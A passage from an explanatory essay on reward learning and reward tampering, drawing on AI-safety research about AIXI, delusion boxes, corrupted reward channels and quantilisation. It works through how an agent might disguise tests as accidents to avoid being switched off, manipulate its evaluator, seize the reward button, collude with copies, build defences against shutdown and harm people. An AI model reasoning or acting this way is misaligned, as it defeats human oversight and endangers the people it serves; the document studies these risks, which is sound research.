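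His reply may underestimate what one constraint can do. A constraint that leaves one candidate in a thousand provides about ten bits, and one that draws on a large body of human behaviour could provide many more. But his critic only roughly sketched such constraints, so nobody could check whether they would be enough. Another participant warned that a plausible assumption may be wrong. Suppose an agent assumes that people are better than chance at achieving their goals. If their actions in fact make the future worse than random behaviour would, the agent would conclude that they want the worse future. Armstrong does not think inferring goals is hopeless, and describes his later research as an attempt to get around the result.

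### Looking beyond behaviour

An agent could also look for evidence of how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only a pair of tens would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice decides to stay in the hand, a decision that two opposite goals could explain. She may want to win money, having judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has judged from his manner that he probably has the tens.

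Someone who could see Alice's reasoning could tell the difference. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. But the observer has to know which part of the process represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour. Variable names might help if the process were a computer program, but in a brain the observer would first have to work out what the activity means.

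Asking Alice is easier, and watching her when she knows Bob's cards would also help. Both methods depend on assumptions, such as that her answers are honest and that she understands her own motives. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A reward-only agent can't ask questions, and the only decision it sees is whether the evaluator presses the reward button.

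### When predicting verdicts is enough

For some tasks, the agent doesn't need to know the reasons behind people's verdicts. If Anna wants to look at pleasant paintings for an evening, her immediate reaction is almost all that matters. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases. The inference goes wrong when someone fails to reach a goal they could have reached and an observer concludes that they wanted to fail.

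Predicted verdicts can be useful even when they are only a rough guide to what someone wants. Suppose Anna's first impression of a painting is the sum of how much she would enjoy it over ten years and a superficial charm that soon wears off, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If an agent picks the painting with the best first impression out of 1,000, she will on average enjoy it over the ten years about 2.3 standard deviations more than a painting chosen at random. An agent that knew her ten-year enjoyment directly could reach about 3.2.

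This depends on the charm being unrelated to lasting enjoyment. If she tires soonest of the paintings that please her most at first, and this effect is strong enough, a wider search for a good first impression will lead to a picture she enjoys less.

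## The button press and the judgement behind it

Suppose Anna's judgement has none of these faults. She stays awake, and she presses the button exactly when the agent shows her a picture she would still enjoy in ten years. Even then, two explanations fit every reward the agent has received. Rewards may come when the agent shows Anna a good picture, or when the button's signal reaches the agent's register. An agent that can only show pictures will do the same thing under either explanation, but if it could press the button itself, its behaviour could depend heavily on which one it believed.

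### Why more presses do not help

The judgement hypothesis links reward directly to the quality of the agent's picture, while the signal hypothesis links it to Anna's signal. The signal hypothesis must also include Anna's taste, because her taste determines when she sends the signal. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when the signal doesn't match the quality of the picture.

| Picture | Signal | Reward under the judgement hypothesis | Reward under the signal hypothesis |
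|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | Does not arrive | 0 | 0 |
| Good | Does not arrive | 1 | 0 |
| Poor | Arrives | 0 | 1 |

In ordinary use, the agent encounters only the cases in the top two rows. Both hypotheses predict the rewards in these cases equally well, so if the judgement hypothesis starts out 1,024 times as likely as the other, it is still 1,024 times as likely after a million pictures.

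The agent could test which hypothesis is right with the cases in the bottom two rows, by showing Anna an ugly picture and pressing the button itself, or by showing her a good one after disconnecting the wire. Because the register records whatever signal arrives, either experiment would refute the judgement hypothesis, and no experiment could refute the signal hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell the message from what it refers to. People may send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, but the agent may decide that sending the reward pleased them, and nothing it observes can refute this.

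An accidental button press can provide the same evidence as an experiment. Suppose the agent has a camera and sees Anna lean on the button by mistake just after an ugly picture. The signal hypothesis predicts a reward, while a judgement hypothesis that allows for random errors in 1 per cent of cycles gives it a probability of 0.01. The odds against the signal hypothesis, 1,024 to 1 before the accident, fall to about 10 to 1 after it. A second such accident makes the odds about 10 to 1 in favour of the signal hypothesis.

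A reward-only agent would notice only an unexpected reward, so it could not tell whether an elbow had hit the button by accident or Anna's taste had changed. For this agent, the two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for actions it hasn't tried, like "always A" and "press whatever the agent prints" in the earlier example. If its actions can affect the signal only by pleasing Anna, it can't run an experiment to tell the hypotheses apart, and the difference between them has no consequences.

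### A magic box and a camera

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly indicates how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent should eventually notice that its past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera. To find out which of the two determines its reward, it can cover the camera's view of the box with a sheet of paper showing a different number. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on it tries to maximise the number in front of the camera.

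Cohen discusses the example at length in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He calls the hypothesis about the box "distal" and the hypothesis about the camera "proximal", because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation. Other proximal hypotheses are possible, such as that the reward matches the number sent along the wire after software has read the digits. The agent could test each link of the chain in the same way.

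The box is magic to rule out the evaluator's mistakes as the cause of the problem. When the virtual dog walked in circles to collect rewards, its teacher could have fixed this by rewarding it only for reaching the house. The box has no such faults, since an agent that maximised the displayed number would by definition make the world better. But the number still has to reach the agent through a physical device. For this reason, Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

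Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply similar reasoning to AIXI. If a computer can simulate the world, AIXI's mixture includes the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. They expect this hypothesis to dominate the agent's beliefs eventually because it is true. But truth alone doesn't guarantee this, because a false hypothesis keeps its weight relative to the true one as long as both make the same predictions along the path AIXI takes. The key-press hypothesis takes over only if it was already more probable or if an accident or a test creates a situation where the two predict different rewards. The magic-box argument gives reasons to expect the agent to run such a test.

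### Six assumptions

The argument is conditional on a few assumptions, and Cohen describes six in the Hear This Idea interview. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to spend the first few attempts working out what the game rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports this assumption by arguing that humans can easily see how interfering with a reward process would bring more reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see it too.

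The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The interviewer illustrates it with a dog breeder who breeds from the best-behaved dog in every litter. The breeder will end up with well-behaved dogs, but none of them needs to know that anyone is selecting them. Similarly, training can favour behaviour that earns reward without producing a system that has any notion of reward.

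Cohen replies that an agent which has to learn new goals as it goes along must treat some observation, such as the score in a video game, as evidence about what it should do. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever we call it. He also doubts that any agent could become far better than every human at maximising reward without trying to maximise it. His first point seems stronger, since he accepts that an agent can master a narrow task without reasoning about its goal.

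The objection doesn't apply to AIXI. A note added to *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly, without a model that predicts the results of its actions. AIXI's mixture contains every computable hypothesis about its rewards, so it meets the first assumption by definition.

AIXI also meets the second assumption, that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen warns that other advanced agents need not plan this way, and says he has designed one that does not. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

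The third assumption is that the agent does not start with a very strong bias against the signal hypothesis. Cohen gives chess as a case where this fails. "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and sends me a reward when it decides that I have won". An agent whose only actions are chess moves would also struggle to find an experiment to distinguish the two. The assumption becomes plausible once an agent's work requires it to understand computers and cameras, because the signal hypothesis then adds little to what the agent already has to represent.

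In a universal agent, such a bias is a difference in program length, and it could favour either hypothesis. If the agent knows only about pictures, the signal hypothesis has to add a room, a button and a wire to its account of Anna's taste. But if the agent already has a detailed model of the room, including Anna and the wiring, a short program can read the reward from the simulated register. The judgement hypothesis then needs an extra rule that picks out good pictures and ignores what the simulated wire delivers, so it may be longer. In that case, even before running any test, the agent would expect the signal to bring reward. The choice of universal machine can also shift the difference by more than ten bits in either direction.

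A reward-only agent is more like the chess player. It would have to discover from the presses alone that there is a room with a button in it, and it has no reason to consider this unless the presses are hard to explain otherwise. The magic-box argument is more convincing for the agent that has read a library, because it knows what buttons and wires are from the same reading that lets it learn Anna's taste from a few presses.

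One of the interviewers suggested that during training, people could hold sheets of paper in front of the camera themselves and tell the agent that these numbers don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell it, such as a second button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera records unless someone presses the second button. This hypothesis is slightly longer than the original proximal one, while the distal hypothesis stays the same length. Many such exceptions might make the proximal hypothesis so long that the agent would ignore it. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work.

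The fourth assumption is that the agent can test the hypotheses without losing much. Cohen considers this very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually think of such a test. Yet he also says that people would switch the agent off if they saw it interfering with its reward. An agent that expects this has to include that risk in what it could lose, so even putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera may be too risky. The assumption then depends on whether the agent can find a test that people don't notice or that looks like an accident.

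The last two assumptions concern what the agent can do with the result. Cohen thinks that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably gain lasting control over its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced one would beat less capable opponents who tried to stop it. These assumptions also affect whether the agent runs the test, because the result has no value to an agent that can't use it.

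### What a test is worth

The agent does not have to find the signal hypothesis likely to consider it worth testing. Suppose this hypothesis is 10 bits longer than the judgement hypothesis, so its odds are 1 to 1,024 and its probability is 1/1025. The agent has a million cycles left and earns a reward in half of them. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can take control of the signal and earn a reward in every cycle, a gain of 0.5 per cycle. The test costs it about one reward, because it has to show a poor picture or two. The expected gain from the test is

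$$\frac{1}{1025} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5 \approx 488$$

The agent therefore runs the test, even though it is 99.9 per cent sure that the judgement hypothesis is right. More generally, if the agent has $n$ cycles left, could gain $g$ per cycle, and considers a signal hypothesis that is $d$ bits longer, a test that costs $c$ is worthwhile when

$$\frac{n\,g}{1+2^d} > c$$

This assumes that the test answers the question and that the agent can then control the signal for the rest of its life. If the agent thought it had only a 1% chance of keeping control, the expected gain would fall to about 5, which is still more than what it loses by running the test. Other changes to the example reverse the decision.

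| Change to the example | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 488 | 1 |
| Only 1,000 cycles left | 0.49 | 1 |
| Signal hypothesis 30 bits longer | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Agent already earns 0.999 per cycle | 0.98 | 1 |
| A 1 per cent risk that the evaluator switches the agent off | 483 | about 5,000 |

With the original odds, the test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 2,050 cycles left. Discounting has a similar effect to a short life. With a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, all future cycles together count as much as 100 undiscounted ones, so the test is worth only about 0.05. Cohen therefore expects a sufficiently short-sighted agent not to run such tests. He points out that short-sightedness does not limit how much the agent can learn, because it can use its entire history to predict the next hour even if only that hour's rewards count toward its goal.

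A stronger prior has an even larger effect, because each additional bit halves the expected gain. With a million cycles left, the agent runs the test if the signal hypothesis is 18 bits longer but not if it is 19. A thousand times as many cycles would raise this limit only to 28 bits. So the chess player can ignore the signal hypothesis even if it expects to play for a very long time.

A generous evaluator also makes the test less attractive. The agent that received a press every time it printed A had no reason to find out what B would do. An agent that earns 0.999 per cycle has almost as little to gain from the test, provided the presses continue. If the agent expects Anna to lose interest after a year, it would gain all the rewards it would otherwise miss from then on by controlling the signal.

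In the last row of the table, the evaluator may catch the agent and switch it off. The agent would lose the 500,000 rewards it could have earned by continuing to show pictures, so even a risk of about one in a thousand would outweigh the expected gain. Close supervision can therefore stop a rational agent from running a visible test, but it doesn't change what the agent believes. The agent can still wait for someone to lean on the button by accident and learn the same thing without that risk.

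### The robot at the blackboard

This calculation describes an agent that compares actions by the rewards it predicts. Other learners may never do this, and an online debate about a simple robot illustrates the difference. The robot has an arm and a piece of chalk, and a person presses a reward button whenever it writes a prime number on a blackboard. Participants debated whether the robot would learn to press the button itself.

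One participant argued that the robot would not work this out. In this account, training gives the robot a model of how its arm moves, how to read the number on the blackboard and how to check whether the number is prime. The robot then chooses the actions that score highest in this model. The button does not appear in the model, so pressing it does not raise the score. If the robot could foresee that touching the button would lead training to change its model so that it wrote fewer primes, it would evaluate that future with its current model and give it a low score. It might even write on the board to ask that nobody push its arm against the button.

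The other participant assumed that training continues while the robot works. If the person starts to reward square numbers, the robot will switch from writing primes to writing squares. If its arm accidentally presses the button, the training process will raise the value of that state and of the states that led to it, so the robot will press the button again. A robot that explores everything within its reach will probably find the button eventually.

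The two disagreed less than this suggests. The participant who thought the robot valued primes agreed that it would learn to press the button after touching it, though perhaps not after the first touch. This participant doubted that the robot could predict the reward before the button had ever produced one.

AIXI can make this prediction. Its formula only adds up the rewards that its programs predict and contains no stored score for primes. Some of these programs predict a reward for touching the button even if AIXI has never touched it. If they have enough weight, AIXI will reach for the button. It also has no reason to protect its habit of writing primes, which was only a way to get rewards. The claim that the robot comes to value the press therefore fits AIXI, but AIXI gets there by planning, whereas the robot in the debate first had to touch the button by accident.

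Until something separates the two hypotheses, AIXI may behave exactly like a robot that values primes. *Reward is not the optimization target* calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers a reward without a finished task to a finished task without a reward. An AIXI agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of the judgement hypothesis might not meet this definition, because it expects the finished task to bring the reward. Cohen makes a similar point about chess in the Hear This Idea interview. Some people would describe an agent as believing that reward comes from winning, and others would say it wants to win, but both descriptions predict the same moves. He prefers the first because it draws attention to the strong bias that keeps the agent from considering other sources of reward.

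Many practical learners store a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Suppose the robot values writing a number at 0.5, because half of its attempts produce a prime, and values touching the button at 0, so it has no reason to touch the button except to explore. After each touch, it moves the button's value a tenth of the way towards 1. The value is 0.1 after one touch, 0.19 after two and 0.47 after six. After seven it is 0.52, and the robot prefers the button.

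For this kind of learner, both sides of the debate are right at different times. The robot chooses each action using its stored values, which may refer only to primes. Between actions, training can change those values in response to the reward signal, whatever caused the signal. Keeping the button out of the robot's reach therefore protects its interest in primes. The same precaution would restrain AIXI less, because AIXI could look for ways to get a person to press the button.

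A stored value function can also attach value to an event between the task and the reward signal. *Reward button alignment* considers agents that have a learned world model and a learned value function, and that get their reward from a physical button on a wall. It argues that such an agent will generally come to want a person to press the button, much as a person or an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. In this account, the agent mainly values the press, a visible event that regularly comes just before the reward, rather than the work or the number in its register.

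An agent with stored values might also avoid the button deliberately. Tomasik (2014) suggests that some agents will be too simple to discover how to fake their reward signals, while others will be clever enough to see that doing so would defeat their present goals. He calls the argument speculative and says experience with real systems may prove it wrong. The argument also requires the agent to have goals about something other than reward before it discovers the button. A robot that values primes could meet this condition, but AIXI does not.

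Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people do not try to have as many as possible. Asked about this in the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replied that evolution is slow and works only on lives people have actually lived. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for it to adapt human behaviour to them. A computer with a model of the world can instead train a system on simulated situations. If the robot's model could predict that touching the button brings a reward, training could raise the button's value using simulated touches, before the arm had ever reached it.

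## When the agent can influence its own rewards

An agent has a reason to interfere with the reward signal if it believes that the signal determines its reward regardless of how well it works. Researchers call this interference reward tampering. The agent raises its reward by changing the reward channel, which includes the evaluator, instead of doing the task. Whether it does so depends on what it can reach and what it expects to happen if people notice.

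### Five points of influence

Before a reward reaches the agent, the evaluator forms an opinion of the work, decides to press the button and presses it, and the wire carries the signal to the register. If Anna's agent had a robotic arm as well as its screen, it could interfere at each of these stages.

| Point in the channel | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Anna's beliefs | Label a cheap print as a famous original |
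| Anna's will | Refuse to show another picture until she presses |
| The button | Press it with the arm |
| The wire | Connect it to a battery |
| The agent's own input | Overwrite the number in the register with a 1 |

Anna can lock away the button, the wire and the register, but she can't protect her beliefs and her will the same way, because she has to look at the screen to judge the pictures.

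Even a reward-only agent could influence Anna without knowing that she exists. Suppose Anna normally presses the button for one mediocre picture in ten, but after two ugly pictures she is so relieved that she presses it for any mediocre one. The agent can then earn a press every third cycle by repeatedly showing two ugly pictures followed by a mediocre one. AIXI would learn this pattern like any other, since its formula has no separate category for manipulation.

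It isn't always clear what counts as tampering. If the agent shows Anna portraits until she learns to appreciate them, she will press the reward button more often and may be glad of the change. Whether this is teaching or tampering depends on whether we judge the result by her old taste or her new one.

### Early warnings

In his 2005 textbook on universal artificial intelligence, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by threatening their human teachers or psychologically manipulating them, which any intelligence superior to humans would be able to do. Without humans to manipulate, AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback. Hutter thought it would probably resist doing so, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the consequences.

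The comparison works only if tampering shortens the agent's life. Suppose the agent has a million cycles left and would earn a reward in half of them by doing its task. If tampering brings a reward in every cycle but leads to the agent's destruction after 1,000 cycles, the agent gets 1,000 rewards instead of 500,000. If it can tamper and still last 600,000 cycles, it gets more reward than it would from the task. Hutter's argument therefore gives AIXI a reason to be careful about how it tampers, but no reason to prefer the task.

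According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so users could not rely on rewards to train it. Yudkowsky later wrote that Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button. Hutter denied ever saying this and said these were mainly open questions.

Daniel Dewey argued more generally in 2011 that reinforcement learning in the real world can produce only agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since this is not a human goal, he argued, such agents will often act against our goals. To a reward maximiser, Anna is useful only because she presses the button, and she is unreliable because she has preferences and sleeps. A motor that pressed the button in every cycle would produce more reward, so the agent has a reason to replace her. Dewey instead proposed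 value learners, which use evidence to learn what they should maximise.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies what happens when an agent can control its own input. In the paper's setup, a device called a delusion box sits between the world and the agent. In each cycle, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the world sends, and the agent receives the result. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always delivers a reward of 1.

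They compare four agents that differ in what they maximise. The agent that maximises reward uses the box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would earn without using the box. It starts using the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For an average reward of 0.5, this probability is two thirds. The agent may well start earlier, because the calculation assumes that without a box, honest work would earn full reward and trying to use the box would earn nothing.

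A goal-seeking agent gets utility from observing that it has reached a particular goal, and this utility halves with each cycle of delay. Suppose it needs ten cycles to actually reach the goal, but could use a programmable box to fake the required observations in three. It will use the box if it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box working. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility from correctly predicting its next input, also uses the box, because it can program the box to send predictable inputs.

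Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting interest in the box, because it wants to eliminate as many hypotheses about the world as it can and learns nothing from a signal it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and don't claim them as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an ideal version that already knows its environment. A knowledge-seeking agent would also be hard to teach with a button, because it treats a press as one more piece of data and doesn't try to earn another.

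Ring and Orseau also point out that their reward maximiser, unlike a drug user, can change the reward part of its input and leave the rest alone, so it can still reason and observe the world. This weakens Hutter's comparison. A reward-only agent is worse off, because the reward is its entire input. If it fills its register with ones, it can no longer notice anything that happens outside.

### True reward and observed reward

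The delusion box gives the agent complete control over its input. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, developed a more general model that also covers sensor faults and badly chosen rewards. The world has a finite number of states, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns the true reward into the observed reward that the agent receives:

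$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

The true and observed rewards may be equal in most states. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. In that state, $C_s$ maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1, so the robot prefers standing in the shower to cleaning the house.

They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Their impossibility theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann applied to a person's unknown goals, concerns the worst case over a class of environments. If this class allows every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then for any policy $\pi$,

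$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{2}\max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

No policy can reduce the worst-case regret to less than half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image, in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. Suppose it could earn from 0 to 100 over 100 cycles in either environment. If it earns 80 in the original, it earns only 20 in the mirror image, where its regret is 80. Its regret is at least 50 in one of the two environments, however it behaves.

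Everitt and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that no agent can outperform a random one. The inequality is weaker, since it allows one agent to have half the worst-case regret of another. They say the result is unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. An agent can do better only if we assume something about how the reward channel fails.

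In a much easier case, only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible. With 100 states, of which at most two are corrupt, it may lose 0.99 per cycle in the long run, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can fail just as badly if it has no other way to check the true reward.

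### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues find that an agent can do much better if it doesn't choose the state with the very highest observed reward. The method, called quantilisation, comes from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. The agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which is corrupt, and the threshold is 0.968. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough for at least 32 states to reach this threshold. The agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of picking the corrupt state, and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per cycle. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94. In general, if $q$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupt and the agent uses the best threshold, its average regret per cycle is at most

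$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

This gives 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, 0.19 if it is one in a hundred, and 0.53 if it is one in ten.

An AI system trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and scored about 20 per cent more than it would have by winning the race. Everitt and colleagues estimate that an agent willing to give up that extra 20 per cent could choose at random from a large range of winning routes.

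They also tested quantilisation on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four good tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard method that relies on stored values, and with a softmax version that chooses more at random. Each agent ran 100 times for a million cycles. The table shows the average true reward.

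| Agent | One good tile | Two good tiles | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning received an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three settings because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilisation earned far more true reward on average, although its results varied widely between runs. With one good tile, an agent that chose evenly between that tile and the corrupt one should earn a true reward of about 0.45. The agents with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 earned much less, which suggests that the program did not choose evenly.

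Quantilisation protects Anna only while honest ways of earning presses greatly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose the agent knows 1,000 ways to please her and one way to reach the wire. If it picks one at random, it will almost always do honest work. If it later discovers 1,000 ways to reach the wire, it will tamper half the time. Quantilisation also fails when presses are rare. If honest work never earns more than 0.3 per cycle and the threshold is 0.8, the agent can only choose ways of tampering.

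Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption in each state is fixed and leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change it. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, but a reward-only agent does not always know this.

### Raising AIXI like a child

An anonymous specialist on AIXI has suggested that designers could train it not to tamper with its reward signal. The specialist accepts that AIXI may learn that tampering is the best way to earn reward, but notes that the designers control the signal at first. They can give AIXI a very bad reward when it tries anything dangerous, and deceive it if necessary, much as adults do when bringing up children. Later they might teach it to do some dangerous things safely.

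The specialist thinks AIXI may be easier to raise than a teenager because it explores no more than is rational. AIXI isn't guaranteed to eventually act well in every environment, which the specialist considers an advantage here. Like the agent that prints A forever and never finds out what B does, AIXI could settle on a view of the world that fits everything it sees but that other actions would disprove. The specialist says such training could work indefinitely in principle but might be very hard in practice over long periods.

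Suppose a successful attempt to seize the button brings a reward in every remaining cycle, and a failed attempt ends all reward. Punishment is then enough to deter the agent unless its chance of success is greater than the share of cycles in which it already earns a reward. The agent would need a chance above 50 per cent if Anna rewards half of its work, and above 90 per cent if she rewards nine tenths.

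Milder punishments are much less effective. Suppose the agent has a million cycles left, earns a reward in half of them, and would go without rewards for only 1,000 cycles after a failed attempt. It should then try if its chance of success is above about one in a thousand. If the reward channel is just a button, the evaluator can use it to punish the agent only by withholding presses.

Whether the agent tries to take over the button depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. Early in training its attempts fail, and it might conclude that touching the button always ends its reward. But the same failures fit the rule that touching the button ends its reward only when someone is watching. If the agent is always supervised during training, it can't tell from these failures which rule is right. Its preference for short programs may favour the simpler rule at first, but an agent with a camera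 and a library can use them to learn about eyesight, locks and absent supervisors. The evaluator is therefore not protected even if the agent never experiments out of curiosity, because it may become confident that an unsupervised attempt would succeed without ever having made one.

The parenting strategy seems most promising for an agent that knows little about people and buildings, but such an agent is less useful. The specialist also suggests a pessimistic version of AIXI. It might be very easy to control and still highly capable, though people would have to push it a little to make it do anything.

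### Useful work for a press

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes accepts that an agent trained with a reward button will want the button pressed, and considers how much work people could get from such an agent. He calls this a terrible plan overall but expects it to tempt people.

In his main example, someone puts $100,000 in an account for the agent and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw a billion dollars from it. They wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, so that lawyers and accountants can look for crimes and other misconduct. The person only needs to check the result and to have kept earlier promises, so that the agent trusts them. They don't need to understand how the agent makes the money.

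Byrnes thinks this would take only a few presses. People didn't need millions of attempts to reach the moon, and someone who enjoys one meal at a restaurant can plan how to go back. His agent already understands the world, and the person describes each task in words, so the presses only have to make the agent want more of them. A reward-only agent would have to learn the task itself from the presses.

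The arrangement works until the agent can manipulate people, steal the button or otherwise escape their control. Byrnes admits that an agent able to make a billion dollars by itself could probably do some of this already, unless people had taken strong precautions, so he also mentions easier tasks, such as making a successful app. The year-long check requires an agent patient enough to work for a press more than a year away, but a patient agent also has more to gain from lasting control of the button.

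Before the agent becomes too capable, people could promise it a button press for a better plan to make AI systems safe. Byrnes thinks the agent might produce a convincing plan that doesn't work, or find it easier to seize the button than to solve the problem. To catch bad plans, people could have a second copy of the agent argue against the first and reward whichever was more convincing. But the copies would have a reason to cooperate, since both would benefit from gaining control of the buttons. Byrnes expects the scheme to fail because he thinks solving the problem and explaining the solution is harder than escaping.

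Byrnes also discusses Nick Bostrom's proposal to replace button presses with secret number sequences, which people could destroy if the agent tried to steal them. The agent would get 99 per cent of its maximum utility from the first sequence, 99 per cent of what remained from the second, and so on. Because all the sequences after the next one would together add only about a hundredth of the remaining utility, even a small extra risk of losing the next one could outweigh the benefit of securing the rest. But an agent that doesn't trust people to keep their promises might consider theft less risky than waiting. Byrnes considers the sequences only slightly better than a button on a wall. The agent could also still deceive the evaluator into handing them over.

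### After seizing the button

Once an agent receives a reward in every cycle, it can't earn rewards any faster, but it still has a reason to make them last longer if something could interrupt the supply. Some commentators conclude that the agent would simply keep pressing the button, because no other plan could bring more reward. This would be true only if nothing could interrupt the supply.

Suppose the agent has a million cycles left and faces a risk of 1 in 100,000 per cycle that someone permanently cuts off its reward. If it only presses the button, it can expect about 100,000 rewards. If it instead spends the first 10,000 cycles building defences, earning nothing, and thereby reduces the later risk to 1 in 10 million per cycle, it can expect about 850,000. An agent that discounted rewards by 1 per cent per cycle would not build the defences, because even removing the risk completely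 would add only about a tenth of one reward to its expected discounted total.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion using a model in which the world can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the agent either remains intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. While intact, it can use the delusion box to get a reward of 1 in every cycle. Maximising reward therefore amounts to staying intact, so the ideal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

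An agent that has to blind itself to use the box can't watch for danger at the same time. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They say this about goal-seeking agents, but it also applies to a reward-only agent that would see nothing but ones.

Byrnes suggests that after taking control, his agent might force people to press the button, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to do it. It might also build more buttons, and would probably want to kill most or all people if it could, to stop them from interfering. He finds the agent's choice hard to predict because its learned values would have to guide it in a situation unlike any in its training. AIXI's values are easier to state because its formula counts only rewards, but whether it would fight, hide or bargain still depends on which it expected to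 keep the rewards coming longest.

### Can AIXI foresee its own destruction?

Some critics doubt that AIXI would protect itself, because they believe it can't understand that it could die. They imagine AIXI dropping an anvil on its computer to see what happens. Its hypotheses are programs that keep producing inputs, and all its experience fits programs that never stop. A program that stops when the anvil lands needs extra bits to specify when to stop. AIXI also isn't among its own hypotheses, because it isn't computable. On this view, an AIXI agent that controlled its button might keep pressing it until it ran out of electricity.

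The specialist who compared AIXI to a child replies that AIXI doesn't need to understand its own workings. For AIXI, having no more inputs is the same as seeing only black and receiving the same reward forever, which its programs can describe. It may not know that the anvil is dangerous before dropping it, but the same is true of any learner that has never come across such a danger.

Because some of AIXI's programs stop printing inputs, its probabilities for the next input can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. For example, if AIXI gives a press a probability of 0.6 and no press a probability of 0.3, its estimated chance of dying is 0.1. They prove that an agent which maximises reward behaves as if death led to a state where the reward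 is always 0.

With an ordinary reward button, dying is therefore as bad as never receiving another press. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards can't be negative and it can expect some reward by staying alive. If all rewards are negative, it will seek death, because the reward of 0 that comes with death is then the best it can get. They suggest that designers might use this to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough, but note that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

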